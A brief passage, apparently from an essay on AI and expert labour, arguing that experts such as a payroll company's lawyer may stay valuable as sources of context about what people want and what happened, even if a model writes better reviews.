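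Experts in such fields may therefore stay useful longest as a source of facts about what people want and what happened afterwards. Even if the payroll company's lawyer writes worse reviews than the model, the lawyer may be one of the few people who can tell it that the finance director trusts this supplier.
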